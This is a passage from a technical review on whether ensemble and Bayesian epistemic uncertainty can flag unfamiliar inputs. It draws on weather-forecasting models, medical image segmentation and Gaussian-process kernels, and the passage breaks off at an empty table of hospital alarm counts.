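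Neither study reports whether the spread was larger before a record than on ordinary days. Wessel and colleagues show individual forecasts for 19 July 2022, when London, Paris and Brussels all broke their temperature records. In Paris, WeatherNext 2's range narrowed markedly as the day approached, and the forecast captured the event. The small spread was appropriate even though the temperature was locally unprecedented, and a warning would have cast doubt on a good forecast.

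Wessel and colleagues found that the AI ensembles did worse at weather stations, where 50–52% of records lay above every ensemble member, than on the gridded analysis, where at most 21% did. Part of this difference arises because a grid cell averages over a large area, which smooths out local peaks. At the stations, 62–63% of records lay above every member of the physics-based ensemble.

Datasets often disagree on whether a record occurred. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases over land and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Anyone testing whether spread can flag records would have to choose which of these cases count as unprecedented, and that choice could determine whether the detector looks good or bad.

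Evidence from warmer climates is scarcer. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and colleagues in which AI models' short-term forecasting skill was fairly robust to climate change. This concerns accuracy and doesn't show how spread would respond. The records of 2022 also partly reflect warming, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, so they test slightly warmer conditions at most.

### A real extreme or a corrupted observation?

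An unfamiliar input may be a real extreme or a mistake. If a thermometer reads 45 °C because the town is that hot, the forecast should include the heat and the public may need a warning, but if the thermometer is broken, the forecasting centre should discard the reading. The artificial hot spot over Canada was closer to a broken thermometer, since no weather had produced it. Epistemic uncertainty could rise in either case, so a forecaster can't tell from the rise alone which response is right.

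Comparing a reading with other information can help show whether it is wrong. Suppose the previous forecast gave 30 °C for the town with a typical error of 2 K, and the thermometer has a typical error of 1 K. Readings should then differ from the forecast by about √(2² + 1²) = 2.2 K. A reading of 36 °C differs by 2.7 times that amount, which is unusual but believable. A reading of 45 °C differs by 6.7 times that amount and is probably wrong. But a severe heatwave that the previous forecast missed could also produce a large difference, so a strict limit would throw away some of the most valuable observations. Nearby stations are a useful second check, because a real heatwave would raise their readings too.

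Models that start from an assembled map have some protection from faulty observations, because data assimilation limits the influence of any single observation. Aardvark takes in observations directly, so any faults reach its encoder. When one instrument contradicts the rest, the observation part of Aardvark's spread might rise, or the encoder might use the bad value without any increase in spread. Almeida and colleagues suggest separating the observation part of the spread from the rest to look for corrupted or deliberately manipulated observations, but say this needs further study.

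## Does the epistemic part say more than total uncertainty?

Epistemic uncertainty sometimes detects unfamiliar inputs better than aleatoric or total uncertainty, most consistently when it comes from an ensemble. Researchers have shown this for corrupted images and for a new group of patients, but not for real implants. In the stent study, HyperDM's epistemic map was almost interchangeable with its aleatoric map.

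Splitting the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts can help in principle, because a change in a small epistemic part may be hard to see in the total. Suppose ordinary pixels have aleatoric variances between 0.5 and 1.5 and an epistemic variance of 0.01. If the epistemic variance rises to 0.1 at an unfamiliar pixel, the total rises by only 0.09, too little to notice among the ordinary differences between pixels. The pixel still stands out on an accurate epistemic map, where its value is ten times the usual one. This advantage disappears if the epistemic map mostly repeats the aleatoric one.

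### Two nearly identical maps

Ou and colleagues compared HyperDM's epistemic and aleatoric maps pixel by pixel within the aorta. The mean rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 would mean that both maps rank the pixels identically. The maps also did about equally well at identifying wrong pixels, regions and images, so they report only the epistemic results. They don't say whether the aleatoric map detected stents equally well. But repeated sampling, which varies only the starting noise, detected stents better than HyperDM's epistemic map did.

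The calculation may explain part of the similarity, although this is an inference that Ou and colleagues did not test. They drew 20 samples from each set of weights, so about a twentieth of the aleatoric variance ends up in the epistemic estimate, assuming that each set used fresh starting noise. If the true disagreement between weight sets was much smaller than that, the epistemic map would be little more than a faint, noisy copy of the aleatoric one. The noise would keep the correlation below 1, because a variance estimated from 20 averages is typically off by about a third. This effect alone could still produce a correlation of 0.96 if aleatoric variance differed enough across the aorta, with about a third of the pixels differing from the typical value by a factor of more than three or four.

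But if the true epistemic variance was half the aleatoric variance, the leak would increase the epistemic variance by only a tenth and explain very little of the correlation. Ou and colleagues don't report the sizes of the two variances. Subtracting the leak and recomputing the correlation would show which case applies.

The epistemic map could still help find a small object even if the correlation of 0.96 is genuine. Suppose two maps rank all pixels in the same order, except that an object covering 2% of the area is at the top of one map and in the middle of the other. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.97. The actual maps were equally good at finding errors, which is stronger evidence against the split.

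### How closely should the two parts be related?

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should be somewhat correlated. If the noise has variance σ² and the training data contains n similar examples, the remaining uncertainty about the average outcome is roughly σ²/n, so noisier data makes both parts larger. Epistemic uncertainty should be high without similarly high noise only where n is small.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*) measured how strongly aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should correlate. They kept the inputs of 13 real data tables but generated the outcomes from known families of functions with known noise, so they could calculate the true uncertainties. The true aleatoric and epistemic variances had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.36 for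 an ensemble, 0.50 for dropout and 0.57 for an evidential network.

The aleatoric and epistemic estimates can have a realistic correlation with each other and still be inaccurate. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

Poor image quality can also raise both parts. A blurred scan contains less information, which increases aleatoric uncertainty, and it differs from the sharp scans used in training, which can increase epistemic uncertainty. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues therefore warn against attributing an ensemble's entropy, variance or mutual information to a single source.

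*Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baur, Samek and Ma, 2025) tests 13 uncertainty methods on networks that check X-rays for 14 findings at once. Baur and colleagues trained five copies of each model and created unfamiliar inputs by adding noise, motion blur, darkened edges or masked areas to half of the test images. The rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric parts was mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 with a vision transformer. With a conventional image network, it was negative for ensembles and dropout. Baur and colleagues argue that the two parts should be uncorrelated, but this seems too strict because the true correlation in the Wizgall study was 0.42.

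Other models have shown much higher correlations. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for one of its networks. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that none of the nineteen methods it covers separated the two uncertainties on everyday photographs.

How a network is trained may matter as much as the formula. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, which should mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty. When they trained all the weights of a Bayesian network together, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. When they added a Bayesian final part to a frozen, pretrained network, it changed by between 0.74% and 1.83%. A small rise in mutual information may be legitimate, because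 noisy labels also teach the network less. But the large difference between the two training methods suggests that the strong correlations in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* partly reflect how the networks were trained, as Toure and Stephens argue.

De Jong and colleagues offer a proof that valid estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty must correlate. If the proof holds, correlation is the wrong test of whether a method separates the two.

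### Do the entropy measures capture the two parts?

For classification and segmentation, researchers also dispute whether expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues (2023) listed properties that such measures should have and found that these two lack some of them.

One proposed property is that the same amount of disagreement should always give the same epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks put the chance of tumour at 40% and 60%, and another two put it at 1% and 21%. Both pairs differ by 20 percentage points, but the mutual information is 0.020 for the first pair and 0.062 for the second. Toure and Stephens give an approximation that explains this:

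mutual information ≈ ½ Σₖ Var(pₖ)/μₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that a network assigns to class k, and μₖ is the average of pₖ over the networks. Dividing by μₖ gives disagreement more weight when the class is improbable. Toure and Stephens defend this as an advantage for rare, serious diseases, because a class with an average probability of 1% cannot have a large variance, however much the networks disagree about it.

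Expected entropy, the "aleatoric" part, averages the noise that the networks *predict*, but they have little basis for that prediction on an unfamiliar input. It can therefore rise because of something the networks haven't learned, which may be why it often works as an OOD detector.

Researchers also disagree about what the true epistemic uncertainty is. Wizgall and colleagues define it as the model's expected extra error, averaged over every function that the training data leaves plausible. For squared error, this is

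epistemic = variance of the plausible functions + (their average − the model's prediction)²

Disagreement within an ensemble can at best estimate the first term, the variance. All the methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested tracked the variance more closely than the full quantity, so they tended to miss the error in the second term.

### Can a network learn its own epistemic uncertainty?

Evidential networks learn to predict their epistemic uncertainty by minimising a loss, and critics doubt that this can work. Each training example has a label but no record of how much the network should know about it. The loss that Baur and colleagues used for their evidential network shows the difficulty. For a predicted probability p, a label y of 0 or 1 and an amount of evidence S, it is

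(p − y)² + p(1 − p)/(S + 1) + λ × penalty for evidence

The first term doesn't depend on S, and the second always falls as S grows. Only the penalty, which measures the distance from a state of no evidence, keeps S from growing without limit.

Suppose half of all X-rays with a certain appearance show a disease, so the best prediction is 0.5. The average loss is then lowest when S is about 49 if λ is 0.01, and about 499 if λ is 0.001. These values are the same whether the training set contained ten such X-rays or ten thousand. At the minimum of this loss, the epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on λ, which the designer chose, and doesn't shrink with more data, although by definition it should.

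Two papers from 2024, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* and *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, question evidential networks on similar grounds. Later benchmarks mostly support these criticisms. In the Wizgall study, the evidential network was one of the two worst methods at recovering the true uncertainties. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues found that evidential networks were among the worst methods at detecting unfamiliar photographs and did worse than a single ordinary network at identifying likely errors.

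The chest X-ray results are more mixed, and they show that a score can rank inputs well even when its values are wrong. With the conventional network, the evidential method detected corrupted images with an AUROC above 0.9, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.4 on average, compared with less than 0.04 for almost every other method.

An ensemble avoids this problem because its disagreement comes from differences between trained networks, not from a variance that one network learned to predict. HyperDM doesn't fully avoid it, because its loss doesn't reward the hyper-network for generating varied weights.

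### Useful without a clean separation

Defenders of these measures reply that a score can be useful for a task even if it doesn't separate the two uncertainties cleanly. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no measure is best for every task. They trained networks on one set of photographs and tested them on three others, estimating uncertainty with ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation. Mutual information gave the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of test set and method, from 0.83 to 0.87. A measure based on squared differences in probability scored only 0.004 to 0.013 lower. The third measure, which counts only disagreement about the most likely class, scored 0.70 to 0.83. All three measure epistemic uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show that the epistemic part works better than total uncertainty.

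The same paper proves that total uncertainty is the right score for a different task, rejecting likely errors, if the estimates are accurate and the aim is to minimise average loss. Other aims can favour the epistemic part. Toure and Stephens trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease and referred the fifth of cases it was most uncertain about to a doctor. Among the remaining patients who needed treatment, the network graded 40% as not needing it when referrals were chosen with total entropy, and 34% with mutual information. Counting only the network's disagreement about the serious grades reduced this to 30%.

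### Which unfamiliar inputs does the epistemic part detect better?

The most relevant comparisons use the same model and the same inputs, and change only the kind of uncertainty. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on lung CT, MRI of tumours behind the nose, and photographs of the retina. As out-of-distribution inputs, they used artificially altered CT and MRI images and real retinal photographs from other cameras. They divided each image's uncertainty by the length of the predicted outline so that large nodules wouldn't look unfamiliar just because of their size.

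In their paper on the limits of the entropy split, Toure and Stephens withheld three classes of photographs or handwritten digits from training and used them as unfamiliar inputs. They compared mutual information with the confidence of the average prediction, a measure of total uncertainty.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Epistemic part compared with | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted chest X-rays | Aleatoric | Better with ensembles, mixed with other methods | Baur and colleagues |
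| Altered CT and MRI, other retinal cameras | Aleatoric | Better for most models, with ensembles well ahead | Christensen and colleagues |
| Newborns, after training on intensive-care patients | Total | Better (AUROC 0.80 against 0.69) | Toure and Stephens |
| Japanese characters, after training on clothing | Total | Better (AUROC 0.72 against 0.67) | Toure and Stephens |
| Withheld classes of photographs and digits | Aleatoric | Often worse | Christensen and colleagues |

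The experiment with withheld classes shows that using an ensemble doesn't guarantee the epistemic part an advantage. As the networks grew larger and more confident, the epistemic part shrank to about 20% of the total uncertainty. Adding networks to the ensemble increased this share and improved detection with both parts, but the epistemic part still wasn't consistently the better detector.

The medical image comparisons mostly test changes to the whole image, many of them artificial. None includes a small foreign object, the case where a separate epistemic map should be most useful. In weather forecasting, splitting the variance did help in the Aardvark experiment, but the missing satellite instrument showed up in the observation part of the variance, not the model part.

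An accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty may not be the best OOD detector. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on chemical measurements of white wine and used the models' epistemic uncertainty to detect red wine. They then repeated the test with red and white wines matched for distance from the training data, so the reds differed from the whites mainly in how their chemical properties combined.

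| AUROC for detecting red wine | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Best two methods at estimating the true uncertainty | 0.98 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Evidential network | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A classifier trained on both colours could still easily tell the matched wines apart (last row). The ensemble detected some of this difference, but the two methods that best recovered the true epistemic uncertainty detected very little of it.

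## Why can a model be confident about an input unlike its training data?

A model can be confident about an unfamiliar input because epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement among the models that fit the training data, and those models may all extrapolate in the same way. Whether they disagree outside the data depends on assumptions built into the model, and some assumptions that improve its predictions also suppress this disagreement.

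### A straight line beyond its data

Suppose a researcher fits a straight line through the origin, y = wx, to 100 data points. The inputs all lie near −1 or 1, and the outputs contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the slope is the noise's standard deviation divided by the square root of the sum of the squared inputs, which is about 1/√100 = 0.1. A prediction at input x then has a standard error of about 0.1 × |x|, which is 0.1 at an input of 1 and 0.5 at an input of 5.

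If the fitted slope is 1, the line predicts 5 at an input of 5. But suppose the true curve rises to 1 at an input of 1 and then levels off. The line fits the data well, because all the data comes from the region where the line and curve agree, but its prediction at 5 is wrong by 4, or eight standard errors. With 10,000 points, the standard error would shrink to 0.05, and the same mistake would be 80 standard errors.

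An ensemble of straight lines doesn't solve this. Five lines fitted to five different samples would have slopes of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 and predict roughly 4.5 to 5.5. Their disagreement reflects uncertainty about the slope, but not the possibility that the true relationship is curved.

The line's standard error could still flag an input of 5, because it is five times its usual size there and would exceed a threshold set on ordinary inputs. It would miss an input of 0.1, which is also far from all the training data. The standard error there is only 0.01, a tenth of the usual value, because lines through the origin converge as they approach it.

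Neural networks are much more flexible than straight lines, but the members of an ensemble usually share a design, a loss function and a training set, so they may extrapolate in similar ways. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions across eight datasets tended to move towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without using the input, such as the average training output for a network trained on squared error. Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the output depended mostly on terms that are the same for every input.

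This tendency to predict something close to a constant on unfamiliar inputs could make the networks in an ensemble agree more on those inputs. If the part of each network's output that depends on the input shrinks to a tenth, and the networks share the same constant, the variance between their outputs shrinks to a hundredth. Kang and colleagues' results suggest this but don't establish it, because they studied how far predictions were from the constant, not how well disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs.

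For classifiers, the constant prediction is the overall frequency of each class, which is usually uncertain. In networks that predict their own noise level, the predicted variance rose as inputs became less familiar. Total or aleatoric uncertainty may therefore rise on an unfamiliar input even when disagreement doesn't, which could help explain why epistemic uncertainty is not always the better detector.

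### Exact Bayesian inference gives no guarantee

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) studied cases where the true posterior can be calculated exactly. Even then, the posterior gave high uncertainty away from the data only under some priors, meaning the assumptions made about plausible functions before seeing any data. The failures of ensembles and dropout may therefore not be due only to their crude approximation of the posterior.

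In a simple example, a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input. A little data from anywhere is enough to show which function is right. After that, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, however far it lies from the data.

For more realistic cases they used Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process has a kernel, k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs should vary together. After one training point x₁ with noise variance σ², the epistemic variance at a new input x is

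k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is the amount that the training point removes.

The RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2l²), depends only on the distance d between two inputs and a length scale l. With one training point and a noise variance of 0.02, the epistemic variance is 0.02 at that point, 0.64 one length scale away and 0.98 two length scales away, close to its value of 1 before training. Only nearby data reduces the uncertainty, which is how an OOD detector should behave.

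Very wide neural networks with random weights also behave like Gaussian processes, and their design determines the kernel. Most common networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Their kernel depends on the angle between two inputs and on their sizes, not simply on the distance between them. If the network has no bias terms (the constants added at each layer), its outputs for an image and a brighter copy are perfectly correlated. The variance for a copy five times as bright is then 25 times that of the original, as for the straight line, and it never returns to the level it had before training.

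D'Angelo and Henning compared kernels on 50 training points arranged in two concentric rings. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but the ReLU kernel, which corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network, did not. Ordinary-sized ReLU networks, whose posterior they approximated by intensive sampling, behaved much like the infinitely wide ones. Changing only the prior on the weights could also drastically change the uncertainty away from the data, even when the networks fitted the data well under both priors.

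The RBF kernel's advantage disappeared on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. The ReLU kernel had an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for the RBF kernel, depending on its length scale. The two kernels performed about equally on unfamiliar digits. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are, and some unfamiliar images were closer to the training data than some ordinary test images. The study shows that Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee useful uncertainty, but that a kernel without such a guarantee can still detect some unfamiliar images almost perfectly.

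They also argue that making good predictions can conflict with having high uncertainty away from the data. They generated points from a sine wave and fitted them with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel, which assumes a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel had about half the error on held-out points (0.014 against 0.029, although both figures varied a lot between runs). But it was also confident far outside the range of the data, because it assumed that the wave continued. That confidence is badly misplaced unless the pattern really repeats, and nobody can tell from the data whether it does.

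### Uncertain about the answer or about the input?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects to any use of a classifier's uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The uncertainty is about which label is right, whereas OOD detection requires knowing whether the input came from the training distribution. A classifier can therefore be confident about an unfamiliar photograph because it resembles one class far more than the others, and it can be uncertain about a familiar photograph that is hard to label.

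They illustrate the second case with a small network trained only to tell cars from trucks. Its confidence on photographs of dogs overlapped completely with its confidence on real trucks. The network had learned the features that distinguish trucks from cars, but its training didn't require it to learn those that distinguish trucks from dogs.

Larger networks had the same problem. Li and colleagues tested several trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, as about familiar photographs. They also found familiar photographs hard to label when these showed several objects, and uncertainty separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar photographs, the usual confidence score missed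 an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar photographs when it wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar ones. The largest network, trained on internet-scale data, still missed 45–56% of the set closest to ImageNet, depending on the score.

These experiments all use the confidence of a single network, so they don't show that disagreement between networks would fail too. Several networks might all predict that a photograph shows two objects, which would keep epistemic uncertainty low. Given a photograph of a dog, some might predict "car" and others "truck", which would make epistemic uncertainty high. Researchers distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty partly to separate these cases.

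The criticism also applies to the main alternatives to uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and found that its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

Even a perfect model of the familiar inputs isn't an ideal detector of unfamiliar ones. In an example from the paper, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that flags inputs that are improbable under the familiar curve will flag values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values would give 0.92, but the designer would have to know in advance which side the unfamiliar inputs lie on.

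### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish with unlimited data?

Li and colleagues argue separately that epistemic uncertainty can't be a measure of unfamiliarity. With unlimited training data, they say, the posterior would shrink to a single function and epistemic uncertainty would be zero everywhere, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

They support this with an experiment in which they trained only the final layer of a network to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty in that layer's weights. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with no epistemic uncertainty.

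The premise holds for the straight line, where unlimited data near ±1 would fix the slope and remove all doubt at an input of 5, but it can fail for a more flexible model. Suppose the model has a cubic term, so that y = ax + bx³, and a and b have independent bell-curve priors, each with a standard deviation of 1. If every training input is exactly −1 or 1, then x³ always equals x, and the researcher can learn only the sum a + b from the data. The table gives the standard deviation of the prediction.

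| Input | Line, 100 points | Line, unlimited points | Line and cubic, 100 points | Line and cubic, unlimited points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The flexible model's uncertainty at an input of 5 stays at 85 no matter how much data it gets at ±1, because data at those two inputs can't separate a from b. But if the inputs varied even slightly around ±1, unlimited data would determine both coefficients, and the uncertainty at 5 would vanish again.

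The RBF kernel has the same weakness, as Karvonen and Oates (2026) show in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*. Under this kernel, functions are so smooth that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. With one-dimensional inputs, 30 distinct noise-free points are enough to bring the variance below 0.00001 across an interval two length scales long, even if all the points are crowded at one end. So the kernel that D'Angelo and Henning present as a good detector becomes overconfident when data is plentiful in one place and absent elsewhere.

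Matérn kernels, by contrast, assume only limited smoothness. Karvonen and Oates prove that under these kernels, the variance at an input can approach zero only if training inputs come arbitrarily close to that input. *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* (2009) calls this the "no-empty-ball" property. A model with this property keeps its epistemic uncertainty in regions that never receive data, so the premise of Li and colleagues' argument does not hold for it.

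It can fail for neural networks too. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) consider a pixel that is black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The network multiplies this pixel by a weight, but the product is always zero, so the training data provide no information about the weight. If the weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior equals its prior. When the pixel is nonzero in a new image, different draws of the weight give different outputs.

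Ordinary training removes this source of disagreement because it usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes any weight the data never uses towards zero. Every member of an ensemble trained this way would have a weight near zero for the pixel, so their predictions would agree when it lit up.

The unlimited-data argument shows that epistemic uncertainty differs from unfamiliarity, but not that epistemic uncertainty is useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested a single layer on top of fixed features, where familiar images probably determine nearly all the weights. Hospitals also train models on hundreds or thousands of scans, not an unlimited number. D'Angelo and Henning question whether uncertainty that remains with unlimited data should be called "epistemic". The name still fits if we count the kind of data missing from the training set, because training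 images with that pixel lit would reduce the uncertainty.

### From classifiers to images and weather maps

Most of these experiments used classifiers, but models that predict numbers can have the same problem. The straight line predicts a number, as an image model does at every pixel. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson (2023) tested common uncertainty methods on eight tasks that required predicting numbers from images. The methods were well calibrated on familiar data, but all became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets.

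Li and colleagues' distinction also applies, in a modified form, to image reconstruction. A reconstruction model's uncertainty concerns the brightness of each pixel, not whether the patient resembles those in the training data. If the model can render an unfamiliar object correctly, its plausible versions should agree and its uncertainty map should stay dark. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them, and its reconstruction error failed to detect them as unfamiliar.

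The failure *rates* of classifiers probably don't apply to models that have to predict every pixel. The results for stents and pacemakers suggested that these models are less able to ignore an unfamiliar object.

Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence for weather models in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*. They trained networks to solve physical equations, including one for how heat spreads along a line. For that equation, they trained on diffusivities (how fast heat spreads) between 1 and 5 and tested on diffusivities between 7 and 8. Most uncertainty methods gave narrow ranges around wrong solutions, but an ensemble of ten separately trained networks gave a range that contained the true solution. On a measure of how poorly uncertainty follows error, the ensemble scored 0.05 on the heat equation and the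 other methods scored around 0.8.

Mouli and colleagues also examined the ten networks' intermediate calculations. These differed considerably even on familiar inputs, but the last layer made the outputs similar, because training had forced all ten networks to match the same solution. On unfamiliar inputs, the last layer no longer cancelled the differences.

Epistemic detection relies on networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs, but they don't always disagree. The five weather networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones all wrongly predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken. Perhaps those networks had all learned the same misleading pattern from thousands of weaker storms, whereas nothing in the heat examples led all ten networks to the same mistake. The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

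### Robustness to scanners silences the alarm

A hospital wants a segmentation model to give the same outline whichever scanner took the image. Engineers encourage this by standardising brightness, training on artificially altered scans and choosing suitable network designs. The better this works, the less the model's uncertainty reveals a change of scanner.

Let f_w(A) and f_w(B) be the outputs of weight set w for the same patient on scanners A and B. If the outputs are equal for every set of weights, then the variance across sets is also equal:

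Var[f_w(A)] = Var[f_w(B)]

No threshold on the variance can then tell the scanners apart, however many networks the ensemble contains.

When networks are partly robust to an unfamiliar kind of input, the increase in their disagreement can shrink faster than their error. Suppose networks normally disagree with a standard deviation of 1, and a new scanner adds an independent disagreement of the same size. The total is √2, or 41% above normal. If better training halves every network's sensitivity to the scanner, the error caused by the scanner also halves, but the total disagreement falls to √1.25, only 12% above normal. Ordinary differences between patients could easily hide an increase this small.

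*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives a simple example. Each input has two features, both usually between about −3 and 3, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best possible classifier ignores the second feature, so it treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0). It is equally confident about both, even though (1, 1000) is far from the training data, and its answer may well be right.

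Making a network more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate on them. Izmailov and colleagues compared a close approximation to the exact Bayesian posterior with ordinary training on small photographs. The Bayesian version was over 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary test images, but only 44% accurate on heavily pixelated ones, compared with 69% for ordinary training. On handwritten digits with simulated fog or altered brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. The weights that training left undetermined could have helped detect an unfamiliar image by making the sampled networks disagree, but they also corrupted the predictions. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps such weights small, which improves accuracy on altered images but presumably also removes some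 of the disagreement.

Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images can also reduce its accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a network to give every label equal probability on a set of outlier photographs, it detected most kinds of unfamiliar object better, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in several leading detection methods, some of which lost about 15% in accuracy when the images contained even slight noise. They also derived a lower limit on a classifier's error on altered images, which rises as the classifier becomes more uncertain about unfamiliar classes, unless the network can easily tell the altered images from the unfamiliar ones. A network may not easily distinguish a blurred scan of a tumour from a scan of an unfamiliar disease.

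Failing to flag an unfamiliar input does no harm when the model is robust and its output is correct. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reflects this in its definition, under which a detector should find inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A missed flag is dangerous when the model has learned to ignore a difference that matters. For example, a network trained to disregard overall brightness might also disregard a disease that makes a whole organ slightly darker, and every member of an ensemble trained this way would have learned to do the same.

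### The case for uncertainty-based detection

Uncertainty isn't guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but its defenders can still prefer it to the alternatives. Valdenegro-Toro calls model uncertainty the "premier method" for out-of-distribution detection because it measures how well the model's training supports a specific prediction. He argues that a detector trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs tends to fail on other kinds of unfamiliar inputs.

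Li and colleagues' results support him on this second point. They trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "anything else", which contained cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the familiar classes. Measuring disagreement between networks doesn't require anyone to choose examples of "anything else" in advance.

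Recent evidence also shows that epistemic uncertainty can detect clearly unfamiliar photographs. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues found that an ensemble was clearly better than a single network at detecting them, though the single network was competitive at identifying likely errors. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such methods address the wrong question, but they point to the strong results of mutual information. They add that these results may depend on the kind of shift.

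Designers can also train a network to make several differing predictions for the same input. Mouli and colleagues gave one network several output layers and added a term to the loss that rewarded differences between their predictions. The network's uncertainty followed its errors 2 to 70 times as closely as that of other methods that need little computation. Zhang, Feng and their co-workers argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs need not reduce robustness. Their method trains separate parts of the uncertainty for detecting unfamiliar classes and for labelling altered images, and they report leading detection results without the usual loss of accuracy. Both methods address real weaknesses, but the evidence comes from physical equations and standard photographs, not from medical scans or weather maps.

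Benchmarks can only show that a detector works on the kinds of input they contain. D'Angelo and Henning point out that unfamiliar inputs include everything outside the training distribution, so no collection of test sets can cover them. They propose instead searching for inputs to which the model assigns low uncertainty and checking whether these resemble the training data. When they examined a wide ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, the images they found with the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

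## What would an alarm based on uncertainty require in practice?

An alarm based on uncertainty would need a much lower false-alarm rate than the usual 5%, a threshold that each hospital or forecast centre sets on its own data, and simple checks that catch what uncertainty misses. Staff would also have to know what to do when the alarm goes off. Small user studies suggest that uncertainty maps save clinicians time, but they don't show that the maps help anyone notice an unfamiliar scan.

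### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a hospital runs 200 scans through its software each working day, or 1,000 a week, and 20 of those 1,000 are unfamiliar. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flags 49 of the 980 normal scans, or about ten a day. If it misses 81% of unfamiliar scans, as the ensemble did on average in the MRI challenges, it finds about 4 of the 20. The hospital then gets about 53 alarms a week, of which 4 are correct. If the detector misses only 8%, as the brightness histogram did, the hospital gets about 67 alarms, of which 18 are correct.

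The results get worse when unfamiliar scans are rarer:

| Unfamiliar scans per 1,000 | Alarms, 81% missed | Of these, right | Alarms, 8% missed | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
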